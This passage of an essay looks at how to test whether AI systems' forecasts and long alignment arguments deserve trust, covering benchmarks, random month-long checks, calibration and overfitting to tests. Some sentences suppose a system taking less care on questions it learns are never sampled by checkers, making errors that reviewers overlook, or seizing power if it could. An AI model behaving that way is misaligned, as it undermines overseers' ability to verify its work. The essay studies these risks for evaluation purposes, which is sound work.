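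The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked mostly alone, without the discussion and updating that normally make them more accurate. It also cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompt, so the model may just have been copying the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objections are reasonable.

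A competition on the forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with current human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The near-tie also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 did much worse than the top ten. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest in August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

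It's less clear how far this skill carries over to other kinds of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens. Safety arguments contain many such claims. Causal questions are even harder to score, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

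AI forecasters have also tended, like people, to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems by the end of the year. These are famous open math problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. A few 5% events should happen, but forecasters have made many errors in the same direction. A system's record on elections and interest rates may therefore be weak evidence of how accurately it forecasts the behavior of future AI systems, and testers should score those forecasts separately.

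Bowkis and colleagues would also test forecasts of related events. This would show whether a system allows for shared assumptions, such as the theory behind their ten favourable papers, when it combines several pieces of evidence.

### Expensive checks on a random sample

Reviewers have time to spend a month on only a few arguments. A developer could have a system write 200 arguments, give each a one-day review, and then pick 20 at random for a much more thorough check. If the developer picks the 20 only after the system has finished, the system can't save its best work for them.

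The results would be most useful if the developer grouped them by how long a proper check takes. In a hypothetical example, suppose two systems, A and B, each complete 1,000 tasks. A proper check takes a minute for 900 tasks, a day for 90 and a month for ten. Reviewers who do only a quick check approve 95% of each system's work in all three groups.

| Time needed for a proper check | Reviewers' approval, both systems | Real success, system A | Real success, system B |
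|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| A day | 95% | 90% | 96% |
| A month | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| All 1,000 tasks | 95% | 96.2% | 96.0% |

System A has the slightly better average because 90% of the tasks are easy to check. Even if it had failed all ten month-long tasks, its average would still be above 95%. But anyone who needs a long safety argument should prefer system B, whose work is almost as good on hard-to-check tasks as on easy-to-check ones.

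For system A, the gap between approval and real success grows from zero to five and then 20 percentage points. So at least 20/95, or 21%, of the month-long work that reviewers approve is wrong. Approval becomes less informative as the work gets harder to check, which is when readers depend on it most. The overall figures show none of this and make the reviewers look slightly too strict.

A reader might extend system A's trend to an argument that would take ten years to check. The odds of failure are 3/97 for the minute-long tasks, 10/90 for the day-long ones and 25/75 for the month-long ones. If a working day is 480 minutes and a month is 20 working days, each tenfold increase in checking time multiplies these odds by about 1.6 between a minute and a day, and by about 2.3 between a day and a month. If the odds kept growing at the slower rate beyond a month, system A would succeed on 53% of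 ten-year tasks. At the faster rate, it would succeed on 34%.

Greenblatt would like a "scaling law style graph" of this kind, although he expects real results to be messier. He would also vary how well people supervise the system during training. If a version trained with one-day reviews did almost as well on month-long tasks as one trained with month-long reviews, its good work would depend less on what reviewers could see. That would be a better reason to extend the trend than the shape of the curve alone.

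Extending the record to work that nobody can ever check still means assuming that the system is as reliable there. Some arguments take a month to check because they have a thousand easy steps. A question such as whether a definition of honesty captures what people care about may be short but have no accepted check. A system could be good at long arguments and bad at choosing definitions, and no number of checks on long arguments would reveal that weakness. A system could also learn that certain questions never come up in the random checks, and take less care over them.

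Some checks are possible but too dangerous to carry out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* compares alignment with training an AI system to make money. A developer could start the system on a virtual trading account, move it to a real one, and later let it run a company. Each step would give more realistic feedback, and the risk would rise gradually. There may be no similarly gradual way to find out whether a very capable system would seize power if it had the chance.

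Even when work can be checked, cost limits how precisely a random sample can measure the success rate. With 40 month-long checks, a measured success rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take about 290 checks, or 24 years of one person's work. A large AI company could afford this, but perhaps not for every new model. Greenblatt thinks companies can afford to let AI systems work on projects that would take people several years, and that the main difficulty is checking the results, which might take people almost as long as doing the projects themselves.

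The thorough checkers will miss some errors too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest estimating how many by having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Suppose the second team finds 30 of 40 planted errors, along with 15 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the papers contained about 20 unplanted errors and the team missed five. But if training has left the system making mostly the kinds of error that reviewers overlook, the team could have missed many more.

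### What the record should include

Each entry should record the exact model version, its instructions and its tools. Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind systems built specifically for forecasting, many of which use those same models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* accounts for this difference by scoring major models with one fixed prompt and running separate tournaments for developers' own bots.

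Instructions can also change how well a model's answers reflect its judgements. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked whether anyone had already studied them. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to judge this directly, it correctly classified 98% of the questions as open. In its ordinary answers, it plainly described only 8% as open and made the rest sound partly studied. When Zyskind built the answers from the model's judgements and separate checks of the cited papers, the figure rose to 95%. An accurate record of the model's judgements would therefore mislead readers about its ordinary answers.

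The record should also include failures and discarded attempts. The simplest way to ensure this is to register each task before the system starts, so that a missing result is visible. Developers should also explain how they chose the tasks. Anthropic, for example, chose the problems in its August 2026 experiment partly because they were comparatively safe to automate, so the agents' record contains almost no work that is hard to supervise.

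The system should also state how confident it is before anyone checks its answer. If its arguments hold up 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence and 60% of the time when it claims 60%, readers learn which ones to rely on. In Sehwag and colleagues' test, human experts correctly predicted only 20% of the experimental results overall, but their accuracy ranged from about 5% on the results they thought hardest to predict without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought easiest. The AI models' accuracy was between 14% and 26%, and stayed at about 20% however confident they were. A reader could therefore have used the experts' more confident predictions, but none of the models'. These models were from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

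### When the record becomes a target

If developers train a system to do well on these tests, a good score becomes weaker evidence about anything else. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training GPT-4.1 on which ideas had won raised its accuracy from about 51% to 77%, but training it on its own written reasoning didn't help. The trained model picked winners more accurately but showed no sign of explaining them better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that much smaller models, which did badly at a similar task before training, did as well as GPT-5 or better afterwards. This doesn't show that the small models had better research judgement in general.

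Developers can produce the same effect without training on the test, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose that 20 versions of a system each have a true success rate of 75%, and the developer tests each on 40 month-long tasks. By luck alone, the highest score will probably be about 88%.

Greenblatt recommends making most improvements with cheap tests and saving the expensive ones for occasional use. Developers can then see how much of an apparent improvement disappears on a different kind of test. Some cheap tests would eventually do harm. For example, if testers reward answers for resembling those of human experts, a system that found a better answer would lose marks. A developer that wanted outsiders to trust the record could let someone else hold the expensive tests and replace each question after using it.

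### The same tests for human authors

Nobody has a record like this for human alignment researchers. The closest results suggest that researchers with a good reputation in a field can still make poor predictions about it. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they were judging. Five of them considered each of 45 deliberately difficult pairs of ideas, and the majority was right about 22 pairs, no better than chance. Individual researchers sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and might have done better with a day.

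Human authors still benefit from years of criticism by colleagues and from reviewers' long experience with people. Greenblatt thinks that experience is partly why trial projects work fairly well for judging human researchers. The fairest comparison would give respected researchers the same withheld problems and random month-long checks as the AI system.

How much weight either record can bear depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose that acting on a sound argument gains b and acting on an unsound one costs c. If the argument has probability p of being sound, acting on it is worthwhile when

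p > c / (b + c)

An argument with a 75% chance of being sound, like system A's month-long work, is worth acting on if a mistake would do less than three times as much harm as a success would do good. That chance could justify reading the argument before others, or paying for an experiment to test one of its claims. If a mistake would do 99 times as much harm, as it might when a company is deciding whether to release a dangerous system, the chance has to be above 99%. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard even on month-long tasks would take about 300 checks without a failure, or 25 years of work.

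For decisions of the first kind, an AI system with a complete record and a flat trend could deserve more trust than a human author known only by reputation, because readers would have a measured value for p instead of an impression. For the second kind, neither a record nor a reputation would be enough without other evidence. Human researchers can't reach 99% on such questions either, and Greenblatt doesn't require AI systems to. He thinks judgement comparable to that of top human experts would probably be enough, and names four people in AI safety whose thinking he considers good enough even though they "disagree a huge amount". He reasons that human researchers would face the same disagreements if they did the work themselves, and that experiments could settle many of them. He also says that handing the work over in a hurry would carry huge risks, and that he would much rather have more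 time.
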